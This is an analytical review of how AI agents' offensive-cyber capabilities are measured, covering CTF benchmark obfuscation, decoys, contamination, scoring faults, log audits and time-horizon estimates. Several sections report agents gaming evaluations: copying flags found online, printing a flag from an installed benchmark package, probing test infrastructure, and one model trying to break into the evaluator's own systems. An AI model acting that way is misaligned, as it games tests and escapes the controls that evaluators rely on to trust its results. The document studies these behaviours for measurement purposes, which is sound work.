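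One of the tasks, Dynastic from Cybench, gives the agent an encrypted message and the program that encrypted it. The program moves each letter forward in the alphabet by its position in the text, counting from zero. "FLAG" becomes "FMCJ", and to recover it, the agent has to move the letters back by 0, 1, 2 and 3 places. Evolve-CTF can give the program's functions and variables random names, and it can add loops that never run, meaningless comments, redundant conditionals and unused functions. The program still computes the same thing, so the same solution works. The most drastic change uses PyObfuscator, a separate program that renames everything, encrypts the text strings and compresses the code.

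Honarvar and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 on 14 tasks from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench. They ran four of the models at two reasoning settings, for a total of 13 configurations. Each configuration had five runs at each version of each task, with a limit of 200,000 tokens per run, so every percentage below comes from 1,040 runs.

| Change to the code | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
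| New names | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditionals or added functions | 89–96% |
| Added loops | 88.5% |
| Loops, conditionals, functions and comments together | 64.0% |
| New names, then all four additions together | 55.7% |
| PyObfuscator, alone or after other changes | 22.9–28.8% |

New names and comments made almost no difference, so these models were not relying on helpful labels in the code. Combining the four kinds of addition reduced performance much more than any one alone. The tool limited the combined additions to roughly the same total size as a single kind, so length doesn't explain the larger drop. However, the tool can place later additions inside earlier ones, which makes the code harder to follow.

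The flag is the same in every version, so a model that had memorised it could have submitted it without reading the code. The collapse under PyObfuscator suggests that this was rare, unless the models needed to see the original code to remember the flag. The experiment can't rule out that they remembered how to solve the task, which would still help once they understood the code.

InterCode-CTF tasks 5, 6 and 24 did not distinguish between models. In each, the agent only has to run a script it has been given, sometimes with a password, and the prompt hints at this. Nearly every model solved every version, often without trying to undo the obfuscation. Honarvar and colleagues recommend dropping these tasks from evaluations. The three tasks also inflate the averages, which cover 16 tasks. If every attempt at them succeeded, they added almost 19 percentage points to every row of the table, and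 the success rate on the other 13 tasks was about 97% for the original code and only 5% to 12% after PyObfuscator.

The models differed most on the versions with all four additions. This could be a model-by-condition effect, or the originals may just have been too easy to reveal differences in ability. When almost every model scores 98% on a task, a harder version can separate the models without favouring any of them. Overall, Gemini 3 Pro at its default setting was clearly ahead and Mistral's Magistral Medium clearly behind, while the configurations in between were hard to tell apart.

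### Whether an obfuscated task tests the same skill

I don't think the PyObfuscator versions test the same skill as the originals. Dynastic tests whether an agent can work out how to reverse a simple cipher. The obfuscated version uses the same cipher, but the agent first has to reverse-engineer the file by recognising that it contains compressed code and writing a program to unpack it.

Reverse engineering is part of hacking, and malware analysts regularly unpack code like this, so the low scores are evidence about a broad construct such as offensive cyber capability. But they do little to show that the models had only memorised the original tasks, because a model that understood the cipher perfectly could still fail to unpack the file.

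The token budget also matters. About 98% of failed runs ended at the token limit, and only 1% ended because the agent had submitted three wrong flags. In a pair of runs on the Cybench task Primary Knowledge, DeepSeek V3.2 recognised the compression both times. In one run, its unpacking script worked and it solved the task fairly easily. In the other, it made a syntax error, tried several approaches that failed, and ran out of tokens after finally getting the script right.

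Something similar may explain part of the drop with the four combined additions. The agents made 8,776 tool calls on those versions and 4,440 on the originals, and many of the extra calls were searches for relevant lines. Reading cluttered code is plausibly part of the construct, but the size of the drop depends on the limit. Honarvar and colleagues did not try larger limits because of the cost. Giving agents the unpacked file would be another useful test. If their success returned to nearly 98%, the loss would be due to unpacking and the effort it takes, and the original skill would be intact.

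Changing names and comments is the best way to test whether a score depends on superficial features, because it requires little extra work from the agent. Scores on these tasks showed no such dependence when tested this way.

### Adding false leads

Planting misleading information in a task can also make it harder. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) added false leads to websites that agents were trying to hack, such as a note pointing to a fake administration page. They did not change the real weakness, the exploit or the flag. They wrote 11 new web challenges and kept them unpublished until after the tests, so the models could not have seen solutions.

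Without false leads, six models captured the flag in 136 of 330 attempts, or 41%. Golinelli and colleagues then tested three of the models with 14 traps and reported results for the five challenges that models solved most often. They also tested GPT-5 on the five most damaging traps.

Gemma-4 31B kept almost all of its successes, while GPT-OSS 120B typically lost half to two-thirds of its successes when a trap offered a false goal or a tempting file or page to explore. This is a large model-by-condition effect, but each combination of model, challenge and trap had only five attempts, and the study includes no significance tests.

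Traps also lengthened successful runs, typically by about 20 turns. In the worst case for Gemma, a fake error page added 39 turns to a challenge that normally took about ten, though the model still solved it in all five attempts. The agents had up to 200 turns and rarely reached that limit. Under a much tighter limit, the same trap would probably have turned those successes into failures.

Records of visits to the decoys suggest that the models differed mainly in how well they recovered after following one. DeepSeek-V4 Flash followed a decoy in 57% of its runs with traps, more often than the other two models, but it solved 87% of those runs and 85% of the rest. GPT-OSS solved 28% of the runs in which it followed a decoy and 65% of those in which it didn't. Agents that were already struggling may have been more likely to follow decoys, so these figures don't directly measure the decoys' effect.

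Golinelli and colleagues did not include a control that added harmless text of similar length. Extra comments had a small effect in the Evolve-CTF experiment, which makes it less likely that length alone was the problem, but the two experiments used different tasks.

I think a drop of this kind mostly means that the ordinary score leaves something out, not that it measures something irrelevant. Defenders plant fake credentials and pages in real networks to catch intruders, so recovering from a false lead is part of attacking a defended system. Most CTF tasks test this skill only incidentally. A clean challenge is still the better test of whether a model can find a particular weakness, but adding decoys better tests whether it could do so against someone who expects an attack.

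### Old tasks and live competitions

The code changes above test whether a score survives small alterations to familiar tasks, but not how agents would perform on entirely new ones. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested the same agents on 180 NYU CTF Bench tasks from 2017 to 2023 and in five live competitions in July and August 2025, when no solutions to the live tasks had been published. The agents all played through one team account, and the software forwarded only the first correct flag for each task, to limit the effect on the human competitors.

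The comparison used three models in two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each model-harness pair had up to three attempts per task, at about $3 per attempt, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Model and harness | NYU CTF Bench | Live competitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
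| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| All | 14.4% | 6.3% |

These are old models, and newer ones score much higher on NYU CTF Bench, but the gap between the two columns is still informative. It is far too large to be chance. The models may have learned from published solutions to the old tasks (contamination), or the live tasks may have been harder.

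Contamination is possible because all three models have training data from after the 2023 competitions. The NYU set therefore lacks a useful comparison group of tasks too new to have appeared in that data.

Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using the weights that the website CTFtime gives to competitions, based on participation, results and votes. The live events were rated somewhat harder, averaging 39.6 against 31.6 for the NYU events. That average is misleading because UIUCTF (69) and SekaiCTF (55) raised it, while three live events had weights of about 25, below the NYU average. The weights also describe whole competitions, so they are weak evidence of how hard individual tasks are for an AI agent.

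SekaiCTF was evidently very hard, since five of the six model-harness pairs solved nothing there. But removing it would raise the overall live rate only to about 8%, so that event alone doesn't explain the gap.

Harder tasks explain the pattern across models slightly better than contamination does. On the logit scale, all three models dropped by nearly the same amount, between 0.87 and 0.97. Contamination could produce the same pattern if all three had learned equally from published solutions, but there is no reason to expect that. The evidence is weak because each drop has a standard error of roughly 0.25 to 0.3. The small numbers also limit what we can conclude from the models ranking in the same order on both sets.

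Lee and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of memory by telling D-CIPHER not to use any "pre-trained knowledge" about a task and to rely on its own reasoning. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini, successes on the NYU tasks fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They interpret the drop as a sign of contamination. I find this unconvincing, because a model can't reliably ignore what it has learned, and the instruction may have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge. The difference is also only about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two sets of runs as independent.

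So the live tasks may well have been harder, and nobody has separated the effect of difficulty from that of contamination. Matching old and new tasks by the share of human teams that solved them would be a better test than matching whole competitions. Either way, 14.4% would have been a bad forecast of these agents' results in those five competitions.

### Giving agents a web search

Published solutions can also affect a score if the agent looks them up during the test. When Lee and colleagues added web search to D-CIPHER, its success rate on the NYU tasks rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 solves across the three models. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 by copying a flag and eight by using a published solution. That is close to the gain of 62 solves, so looking up answers could account for most of the gain, but not necessarily all of it, since some attempts may have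 failed and the agent might have solved some of those tasks anyway.

The new prompt also told the agent to begin with a web search, so the experiment measured the combined effect of having a search tool and being told to use it. This is probably larger than the effect of the tool alone. On Cybench in 2024, by contrast, web search made little difference.

These results are easy to confuse with the evidence about memory. The study found 71 online lookups. Success dropped 29% in a separate experiment, in which the agent had no web search and a prompt told it to ignore prior knowledge. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* incorrectly describes the lookups as "memorization events" and attributes the drop to their removal.

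Attackers use the web to look up known vulnerabilities and techniques, so a test without internet access may underestimate what a model could help them do. But when a benchmark's solutions are online, web search can also give the model the answer and instructions for getting it, which a real company would not publish about its own secrets. Fresh tasks let evaluators leave web search on without this problem, at least until somebody posts the solutions.

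### Changing how answers become scores

The clearest cases of a score depending on something other than skill come from the scoring. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and 48,662 questions. They treat a score as the result of a series of steps in which software chooses the questions, writes the prompt, generates a response, extracts and marks the answer, and combines the marks.

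All eight are question-and-answer tests. In the parts the audit used, MMLU-CS, CyberMetric, SecBench, SecEval and RedSage-Bench have only multiple-choice questions, and SECURE has multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench also require short structured answers, such as an attacker's name or a code for a vulnerability's severity. None of the eight requires the model to run a command or attack a target.

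| Change | Benchmark and model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the response continue past the first line break | RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | 0% | 85.9% |
| Raise the output limit from 5 to 16 tokens | SecEval, GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Accept responses that start with the right answer, instead of requiring an exact match | RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Count unreadable answers as wrong instead of leaving them out | One CTI-Bench task, Gemma-4 | 100% | 0.2% |

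In the SecEval case, the company serving GPT-5.4 rejected any request for fewer than 16 tokens. The benchmark graded the error messages as answers, and a few happened to contain the right letter. Gemma-4 scored 100% because only two of its 1,000 answers were readable and both were correct. It scored 70.9% when answers were read consistently, so neither of the original scoring rules gave a good estimate of its ability.

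The scoring method can also change which model ranks higher. On RedSage-Bench, evaluators can read the answer from the model's written response or take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. On the same questions, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% by the first method and 86.6% by the second, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%.

Berriche and colleagues then reran every benchmark with prompts, settings and scoring as uniform as the questions allowed. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. The choice of questions could not explain changes this large, but the audit didn't measure how much scores vary when a model answers the same questions again.

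The largest effects usually came from outright faults that affected one or a few models. Using a different rule to extract answers changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among affected models was 1.3 points. Most scores from a working test are therefore less fragile than the extreme cases suggest. On a leaderboard, however, a low score caused by a fault can look just like a low score from a weak model.

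Berriche and colleagues say that such mechanical faults may occur in other fields, but they didn't test this. CTF scoring avoids some of them because checking a flag doesn't require anyone to interpret an essay or decide whether two names refer to the same attacker. Other faults have close equivalents in agent tests, such as Cybench's original token limit and InterCode's way of reading commands.

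The success rate also depends on how attempts are counted. Lee and colleagues recorded 158 successes in 3,024 attempts on NYU CTF Bench, a rate of 5.2%. Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded gives 14.4% for the same experiments. Both rates are correct, but the first measures success per attempt and the second measures success within three attempts.

Of those attempts, 870 stopped because a program hung, for instance when an agent opened a text editor and couldn't exit. Excluding them raises EnIGMA's success rate from 6.2% to 7.7% and D-CIPHER's from 4.3% to 6.9%, which narrows the gap between the two harnesses from 1.9 to 0.8 percentage points. Excluding them would be too lenient when the agent opened the editor by mistake, but counting them all as failed hacking attempts penalizes the model for the harness's inability to close a stuck program.

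## Audits of how agents obtained the flag

Most harnesses log each run, including the agent's commands, their output and sometimes the model's reasoning. These logs can show why a run scored 0. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same vulnerable machine. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fully exploited it in 85 runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 61. An early draft listed some of Claude's failures as safety refusals, but the full logs showed that 39 of Claude's runs were cut short because Anthropic's service was overloaded. Those 39 runs could account for all of Claude's failures, so Claude may have succeeded in every run it finished and may have ranked behind Gemini because of the overload.

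Logs can also show how far a failed agent got. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar describes manually reviewing 54 failed attacks on web applications for the security company ProjectDiscovery. The agent failed to discover the weakness in only one attack, while in 46 it attacked the right weakness but couldn't finish. One agent worked out the whole attack but failed because it forgot to encode an ampersand. Koyalwar could not tell how many of these agents lacked the skill and how many would have succeeded with more turns or another try. Two ways of measuring this gave results that differed by a factor of about five.

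A score of 1 can be just as hard to interpret, because the agent may have found the flag in an open folder, copied it from a published solution or remembered it instead of breaking in. Asking the agent doesn't reliably show which of these happened. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, in cyber tests, models that had tried to get round the rules described this as wrong less than half the time.

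### Reconstructing a run

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, audited 1,435 runs with a system called CTF-Abacus. All the runs used the multi-agent harness D-CIPHER. CTF-Abacus first arranges everything the agents did in order of time:

$$T=(e_1,\dots,e_n),\qquad e_i=(a_i,o_i)$$

Each step pairs an action, such as a command, with the observation that followed it. A language model judge labels each step with a technique and a phase of a penetration test, such as gathering information, analysing weaknesses or exploiting them.

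The three most important steps are the flag's first appearance (*f*), the first submission (*s*) and the first step that actually exploits the target (ξ). CTF-Abacus reads *f* and *s* directly from the log, but the judge has to infer ξ. CTF-Abacus also records whether the flag first appeared in the environment, in an external source or in the model's own reasoning.

Take two invented runs at the same task, a website whose flag is on the administrator's page.

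| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the site and finds a login form | Opens the site and finds a login form |
| 2 | Enters a quotation mark as the user name and gets a database error | Tries common folder names and finds one called "backup" |
| 3 | Exploits the faulty database query to log in as administrator (ξ) | Downloads a copy of the database, which contains the flag (*f*) |
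| 4 | Opens the administrator's page, which shows the flag (*f*) | Submits the flag (*s*) |
| 5 | Submits the flag (*s*) | |

In the first run, the flag appears after the exploit, so CTF-Abacus classifies the run as a genuine solve. In the second run, the flag came from the target, but CTF-Abacus classifies the run as an "undemonstrated exploit" if the judge finds no exploit in the log. The benchmark's own scoring gives both runs a 1.

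### What 1,056 flags rested on

Milner and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, on 240 challenges from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, a Hack The Box set and the small benchmark CTFTiny. Nearly every model attempted nearly every challenge once. They excluded 47 unusable runs, and a correct flag appeared in 1,056 of the remaining 1,388. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol, judged each run separately, and the results below come from the Claude judge. Researchers then hand-sorted the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning.

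| Where the flag first appeared | Class | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Target, after an exploit | Genuine solve | 770 |
| Target, with no exploit before it | Undemonstrated exploit | 151 |
| Outside source | Looked up | 8 |
| Reasoning | Derived (worked out without running anything that showed it) | 115 |
| Reasoning | Recalled from training | 9 |
| Reasoning | Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 |

Agents were observed using an exploit to obtain 73% of the flags overall, and between 62% and 87% on the individual benchmarks. Exposed flags were far more common than flags obtained from memory or lookups, which account for only 17 cases. But those 17 cases can't be used to estimate contamination, because when an agent remembers a published solution and carries it out, the result is counted as a genuine solve.

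When Milner and colleagues counted only the solves they classed as genuine, the six models' scores fell by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. Across all 1,388 runs, 286 flags lost credit, an average drop of 20.6 points. This rule is harsh because it denies credit for 115 flags that the agent correctly worked out. Restoring those flags reduces the average drop to 12.3 points.

The order of the models changed too. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the ordinary and verified scores was 0.60 with the benchmarks pooled, 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on the Hack The Box set. But there were only six models, so a single model dropping from first place to fourth is enough to lower the correlation from 1 to 0.66. The size of the correction had no detectable connection with the model. Which model made the attempt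 explained 0.2% of the variation between runs, less than the 0.4% expected by chance, while the benchmark explained 3.7%. So the audit found no sign that some models rely on shortcuts more than others, and much of the reordering was probably among models with close scores.

Reconstructing whole runs takes a lot of work. Milner and colleagues tried a quicker check, which classified each flag by keywords in the command that first produced it. It marked 28% of the flags backed by an exploit and 29% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it did not separate the two groups. A command that prints all the readable text in a program may be the last step of a careful analysis or the first thing an agent tries.

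### How far to trust the classes

Security researchers reclassified 92 of the runs without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with the system on 93.5% of the runs it called genuine solves and 86.7% of those it called undemonstrated exploits. If the sample is typical and every disagreement moves a run to the other class, about 50 runs would lose the genuine-solve label and 20 would gain it, so the overall share of genuine solves would fall only from 73% to 70%. However, a random sample of 92 runs would include only about 15 undemonstrated exploits, so the system's error rate on that class is very uncertain.

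The judges also had no reference solutions. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that models reviewing logs without the official write-ups wrongly labelled solutions as unintended, particularly on CTF tasks. The models became much more reliable once they had the write-ups. Flags appear in so many places that finding one in a file may be the intended solution.

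This problem is worst for easy tasks, and Milner and colleagues accept that a real solution to a trivial challenge can look like a shortcut. InterCode-CTF, whose tasks took their authors a few minutes each, had the largest correction of the four benchmarks, at 29.8 points, and some of that correction is probably misclassification.

Misclassification is a less likely explanation on Cybench, where 31% of the recovered flags came from neither an exploit nor a valid derivation. The problem there is the test conditions. Milner and colleagues stopped each run at $3 and used a single harness, and the median model recovered the flag in only 36% of its Cybench runs, although the older Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 100% in Anthropic's tests. In at least one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target and took the flag from the organisers' solution, which it found on GitHub. Similarly, in an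 InterCode-CTF run, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from memory.

Conditions like these remove genuine solves but leave the shortcuts, so shortcuts make up a larger share. With a working network and a larger budget, that share might therefore be well below 31%. In an extreme case, AISI accidentally set up an impossible test, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. Koyalwar also saw agents target the test machinery mostly on unsolvable tasks.

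Each model attempted each challenge only once, which also limits the findings. Among the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40% had a mixture of exploit-backed and other flags. Milner and colleagues interpret this as an interaction between the challenge and the model. It might equally be luck, since the same model could find an exposed flag in one run and miss it in the next. Running each model several times on each challenge would help distinguish these explanations.

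### Whether a shortcut counts as skill

Evaluators disagree about how to treat the second invented run. CAISI's *Background* judges a run by the evaluator's intent, because an unintended solution means the test may not be measuring what its designers think it is, regardless of what the model understood. AISI judges it by the scope and rules of the task, so using an open folder on the target might be allowed if nothing in the instructions excluded it.

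Agents have a strong claim to credit when they find a real weakness that the designers overlooked. In the runs Koyalwar audited, half of the solves departed from the intended path, and 27% used a different exploit. A human competitor who did that would get full points. Koyalwar also found that agents usually guessed the right vulnerability at once, without a systematic search, and argues that recognising patterns this well is a skill in its own right. In six challenges, however, agents could get the flag without exploiting anything, in one case by making an ordinary purchase.

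A useful test is whether the shortcut would exist outside the benchmark. Companies sometimes leave backups in public folders, so an attacker could use the second run's method. On a challenge called 1nsayne, one of Lee and colleagues' agents installed the Python package that distributes NYU CTF Bench and printed the flag, which nobody could do outside a benchmark. CAISI found a similar shortcut in its own tests, where a configuration file left accessible to the agents contained the answer to a Cybench task.

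Other cases are valid evidence for some claims but not others. CAISI asked GPT-4o to make a server hang by exploiting a known vulnerability. GPT-4o instead sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program accepted this as a solution. The run is fair evidence that the model can overwhelm an unprotected server, but no evidence that it can exploit the vulnerability. Hamin and Edelman report that such attacks produced the solution in at least 4.8% of CAISI's runs on its internal version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known software flaws.

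Restrictions on agents can also be too broad. CAISI used to tell agents not to look up any additional information about these flaws, which ruled out downloading the source code of the software under attack. Human researchers routinely do that, and CAISI now allows it.

CTF-Abacus relies on the order of events, which cannot always show whether a solve was genuine. In one of Koyalwar's runs, the agent had a working attack on the database at turn 6, but at turn 11 it found an exposed password and used that to get the flag. The rule in Milner and colleagues' study would apparently count this as a genuine solve because an exploit came before the flag. The agent had shown it could attack the database, but it didn't use that attack to get the flag.

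A solve that relies on a shortcut is weaker evidence of capability, even if the shortcut is fair. If an agent can get the flag by opening a backup folder, the task is easy, whatever difficulty its organisers assigned. An evaluator who counts the solve should lower the task's difficulty rating.

### Credit for part of an attack

Evaluators can use logs to give credit for partial progress as well as to take credit away. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeepRed, a benchmark of ten vulnerable virtual machines, each with a published solution. The researchers turned each solution into a series of yes-or-no checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold. An agent's score is the share of checkpoints it passes.

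In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag on any of the ten machines, so scoring only the final flag would have given them all zero. With checkpoint scoring, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 35%, the next best of the ten models 22%, and Nemotron-3 Nano 5%. Each model had three runs per machine, with at most 60 steps per run.

Assigning the checkpoints is itself a measurement, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested its reliability more thoroughly than most. Pairs of human raters scored 60 logs and agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). In the automated version, one language model summarises the log and another scores the summary. The best pair of models reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human raters, almost as high as the humans reached with each other. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was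 worse than chance with all four scoring models, presumably because the summaries left out the evidence. How reliability declines with log length and how many logs a person should check are still open questions, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026).

Partial credit has its own validity problems. Every checkpoint counts equally, so a model can earn a respectable score from early exploration without being able to take over anything. Like Cybench's subtasks, the checkpoints also depend on one another, so an item response model that treated them as independent would overstate the precision of its estimates. The rubric also assumes a single route to the flag. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no alternative routes in the logs they read by hand, but an agent like the one that found the backup folder would skip several checkpoints.

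### Preferred attacks

Two agents with equal scores may also attack very differently. In *CyBiasBench*, Lim, Ju and colleagues (2026) recorded the web traffic of five agents attacking three applications and sorted the requests into ten attack families, such as SQL injection (inserting commands into a database query). The agents chose freely among these families in 180 sessions and were prompted to concentrate on one family in another 450.

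When agents could choose which attack families to use, Claude Opus 4.5 tried an average of 7.8 per session and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried 3.1. Their success rates per attack request were almost the same, at 32.4% and 31.7%. The five agents differed far more in the variety of their attacks than in their success rates.

Lim and colleagues conclude that these preferences belong to the agent and hardly depend on the prompt, which somewhat overstates their evidence. On their measure of distance between two mixes of attacks, changing the prompt moved an agent by 0.038 on average, compared with an average distance of 0.054 between agents. The preferences did persist under direct instruction. When told to focus on one attack family, agents complied more closely if they already favoured it, and average success fell for all five agents, by between 0.8 points for GLM 5.1 and 13.6 for Gemini.

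This makes the choice of benchmark tasks more important. A set with many SQL injection tasks could favor an agent that tries SQL injection first, especially when the budget leaves no time to try another approach. A single ability score can't represent such an interaction between particular tasks and particular models. Lim and colleagues measured successful requests rather than solved tasks, so the size of any such effect is unknown. They also do not identify whether the resistance to instruction comes from training, prompting or the environment.

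### Earned flags and changed conditions

Messick treated evidence about how test-takers arrive at their answers as part of construct validity. Audits of logs supply this evidence for agents. They can show that an agent used an exploit to obtain a particular flag, or reveal a source of construct-irrelevant variance such as a leaked file, but they do not establish measurement invariance.

Suppose a model earns 20 of 40 flags on an Ubuntu machine and 30 of 40 on Kali, all with real exploits. Every solve would pass an audit, but the scores would still depend heavily on the machine. If three tasks expose their flags on both machines and every model finds them, those tasks provide no evidence of hacking ability, but they don't violate invariance because they behave the same way on both machines. Milner and colleagues ran all their tests in one harness with one spending limit, so their results cannot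 show a difference between conditions, however accurate the classes are.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) audited 22 models on the same 23 Cybench tasks with three prompts: one with no warning against cheating, one with a standard warning and one with a severe warning. Without a warning, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated. The warnings reduced cheating, but eight models still cheated successfully under the severe one, and the method shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure.

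The 37.1% is far above the 0.3% that Hamin and Edelman give for CAISI's Cybench runs, partly because the 37.1% is a share of successful runs, while the 0.3% is a share of all runs. If a model succeeds in 30% of its runs, cheating in 37.1% of the successes amounts to 11% of all runs, which is still far above 0.3%. The choice of models may explain some of the remaining gap. CAISI tested mostly older models, and it found successful lookups only with o3 and GPT-5, which it describes as more recent and more capable.

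The prompt changes how agents get their flags, and the ordinary pass rate changes with it. Comparing each model's honest solves, task by task, under the different prompts would show whether the prompt also changes how well a benchmark measures hacking. If a warning removes the cheated passes and leaves the honest ones unchanged, the shortcuts had only inflated the score. If honest solves increase, some agents had been taking shortcuts on tasks they could have solved properly, and the test without the warning had not measured part of their ability.

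## Time horizons and token budgets

The results so far are shares of tasks solved, which mean little to a reader who doesn't know the tasks. A time horizon expresses them in human working time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model solves at a stated rate, such as 50%. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in 2025 for software engineering, and others soon applied it to hacking. The calculation doesn't include the time the model takes, so a three-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work unattended for three hours.

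### From human time to a success curve

The two-parameter model gives the chance of success as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)) and estimates the difficulty *b* from the test results. The time-horizon method fixes *b* in advance as log₂ *t*, where *t* is the human time for the task, so each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty. Putting ability on the same scale, as log₂ *h*, and writing β for the slope gives

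$$P=\sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)$$

When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. For any other success rate *q*, solving for *t* gives

$$t_q=h\cdot 2^{-\operatorname{logit}(q)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of three hours and β is 0.7. The logit of 80% is 1.39, and dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98 doublings of task length. The 80% horizon is 180 minutes divided by 2^1.98, or about 46 minutes. Because 0.7 is close to the natural logarithm of 2, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are about *h*/*t*, where *h* is the 50% horizon. The model's odds on a 12-hour task are therefore about one to four.

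The slope matters as much as the horizon for anyone who cares about reliability. With β at 0.4, the same three-hour horizon gives an 80% horizon of only 16 minutes. METR's original method fits a separate slope for each model, so two curves can cross. A model with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.4 has a longer horizon than the model in the example at 50% but a shorter one at 80%, about 22 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. Using a single slope for all models predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures, and it also makes the ranking the same at every success rate.

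When the test setup makes a task impossible, as happened with task 7 of InterCode-CTF in the joint testing exercise, fixing difficulties in advance lowers the estimated ability of every model that tried the task. An item response model would give such a task a high difficulty, but the horizon model keeps the difficulty implied by the task's human completion time.

### Three sets of cyber estimates

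*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) was the first study to apply time horizons to hacking. Peters, who called it a rough research note, combined 552 tasks from five benchmarks: InterCode-CTF, Cybench, 50 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, and two sets of short exercises in writing shell commands. Each model had one attempt per task and at most 15 or 25 tool calls on the CTF tasks. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months since GPT-2 in 2019.

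Only the Cybench times, which are first solve times, came from competition records. Peters, a software engineer, estimated nearly all the others, mostly with help from an AI model, and used the Cybench times as reference points for the other CTF tasks. Peters later agreed that relying on the fastest teams could be a significant reason the cyber horizons were so much shorter than METR's software horizons of about an hour.

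An error of this kind may not affect the trend. If every human time is too short by a factor of three, every horizon is too short by the same factor and the doubling time doesn't change. But if only the times for long tasks are too short, correcting them raises the horizons of recent models more than those of old ones, which makes the estimated growth faster.

*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a plan for a larger study that would include several runs per task, professional time estimates and tasks based on real vulnerabilities. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published that study in 2026. According to *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), it had 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten offensive security professionals, and added CVE-Bench and CyberGym to the earlier benchmarks. The 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus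 4.6.

AISI uses its own suite of narrow tasks, each of which tests a skill such as reverse engineering or web exploitation in a self-contained setup. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) reports that human experts were timed completing over a third of the tasks, and that experts estimated the times for the rest. AISI emphasises the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If β were 0.7, the 50% horizon would be about an hour.

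| | Peters | Lyptus Research | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of human times | Mostly estimates made with AI help | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | Over a third timed, the rest estimated |
| Limit per task | 15 or 25 tool calls on CTF tasks | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Doubling time | About 5 months since 2019 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

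Much of the increase in time horizon from six minutes in mid-2025 to three hours in early 2026 must come from changes in the test, so the two figures don't belong on one curve. The increase amounts to five doublings in about eight months, which would take more than two years at Lyptus's faster rate. One change was to the human times. Peters put the tasks in InterCode-CTF at between 10 seconds and 10 minutes, while *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, gives a range of 4.5 to 41 minutes. Since Peters used all 100 tasks, a different selection can't explain the longer maximum. InterCode-CTF's creators reported an average of 3.5 minutes, which is below the shortest time in the Lyptus range.

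The doubling times since 2019 also disagree by a factor of two, and the oldest models probably explain much of this. Counting back from six minutes at five months per doubling puts GPT-2 at about 0.03 seconds, far shorter than any task Peters used, so the start of that trend is an extrapolation. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* shows GPT-2 at 30 seconds in the Lyptus study. That much higher starting point makes the later growth much slower.

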